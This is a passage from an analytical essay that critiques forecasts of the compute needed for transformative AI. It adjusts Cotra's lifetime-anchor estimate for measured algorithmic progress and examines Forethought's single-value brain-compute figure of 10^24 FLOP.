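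Byrnes reasonably replies that companies' failure to train a transformative model by 2020 doesn't show that 10^24 FLOP is too little if the right algorithm was still undiscovered. But Cotra was estimating the requirement with the methods people had, and the argument from the companies' failure holds for that purpose.

### Converting the requirement to 2026 algorithms

The figure of 10^27 FLOP assumes the algorithms of 2020. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so the requirement falls over time:

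requirement in a later year = 2020 requirement ÷ (yearly gain)^(years since 2020).

Cotra included this improvement in her forecast. Hadshar (2023) reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra's halving times for the requirement ranged from 2 to 3.5 years across the six anchors. The lifetime anchor has the longest, 3.5 years, so its requirement falls by a factor of about 1.22 each year. Cotra also limited this anchor's total improvement by 2100 to about a hundredfold.

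Progress turned out to be much faster. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model as a whole assumed a yearly gain of 1.3 times, while the measured gain was 3 times. The measured figure comes from Epoch AI, via John Crox's 2025 report card on a later version of the model. Over six years, the two rates reduce the requirement by factors of 4.8 and 729.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly gain | Reduction, 2020 to 2026 | 10^27 FLOP becomes |
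|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for the lifetime anchor | 1.22 | 3.3 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Cotra's model as a whole | 1.3 | 4.8 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | 23 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Measured rate in Alexander's review | 3 | 729 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

Cotra relied mainly on the evidence in the third row. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the best image-recognition model of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, to reach the same performance, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can't directly optimise the training of a model nobody has built, and they may have to solve several separate problems in vision, language and movement.

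Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on how hard the task is. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, while more remained to be found at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of her model, out of its four main parts.

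The faster rate is uncertain too. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, which would reduce 10^27 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP by 2026. Their 90 percent interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months. At 22 months, the requirement would be about 10^26 FLOP. At 2 months, it would be about 10^16 FLOP, which is too low to be credible, so the fast end of the interval can't reasonably be extrapolated over six years.

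These rates also come from tasks that models can already do, such as predicting text, and a transformative model might benefit less from the same improvements. Cotra's definition allows researchers two to five years to design the model, so the 10^27 may already include some of the progress since 2020. If it does, dividing by all six years of gains overstates the reduction.

Her limit of a hundredfold improvement matters even more. At a threefold improvement per year, researchers would reach it in a little over four years, and the requirement would then stay at 10^25 FLOP. Such a low limit is hard to defend. If the brain total really is 10^24 FLOP, learning can be a thousand times more efficient than Cotra's median, yet her limit would keep machines ten times less efficient than the brain until 2100.

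With progress of 3 times a year, the result is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the original brain total only by a coincidence of dates. A little over six years of progress at that rate cancels a factor of 1,000, and the same calculation for a year later gives less than half of 10^24 FLOP.

The largest training run with a published figure is OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. It used nearly 10^27 calculations, according to a New York Times estimate cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That roughly equals Cotra's unconverted 10^27 and exceeds every figure in the last column of the table. But Cotra's figure is a median. Before any low values are removed, half of the probability lies above it, some by many orders of magnitude.

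### Forethought's use of 10^24 as a single value

The research note from Forethought on the physical limits to AI progress uses the brain total without an adjustment factor or a range. Its purpose is to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become. The note projects that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, by assuming that the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a human brain, then

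10^29 ÷ 10^24 = 10^5,

so a person would learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than GPT-6. The note adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, taken from Davidson and Houlden, for ways in which software could improve on the brain and on the way people learn. This gives 9 to 15 orders of magnitude in total, with a midpoint of 12.

The ratio of 10^5 is an adjustment factor like Cotra's. Cotra uses hers to raise the estimate of the compute needed to train a machine, because machines learn inefficiently, whereas Forethought treats that inefficiency as room for improvement.

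Dropping the range around 10^24 makes the first part of the estimate look much firmer than it is. If the brain total could be anything from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, the gap is between 3 and 7 orders of magnitude. The effect on the final answer is smaller because the allowance for improving on the brain is already wide, at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. If we treat that as a 90 percent range and combine the two as independent quantities, the total is about 8.4 to 15.6 orders of magnitude, close to the 9 to 15 obtained without the range around 10^24.

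Carlsmith's wider probabilities for models that keep every neuron and synapse would matter more, because they imply about a 9 percent chance that the brain total exceeds 10^29 FLOP. In that case the projected run would use less computation than a human upbringing, and the first 5 orders of magnitude of improvement would not exist. The note claims "at least 5 more OOMs", but a single value for the brain can't support a minimum.

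The projection for GPT-6 was also too high. GPT-6 Astra was reportedly trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, about 3 orders of magnitude more than the brain total, so the same method gives a total of 7 to 13 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 10. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will likely be possible by 2030, so a run of 10^29 may still come later in the decade.

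Any such ratio measures efficiency only if both kinds of training produce equal ability. Forethought acknowledges that an operation in GPT-6 might be more or less useful than one in a brain. If training GPT-6 produced ten times as much useful ability, by some measure, as one person's upbringing, the efficiency gap would be a tenth as large for the same FLOP.
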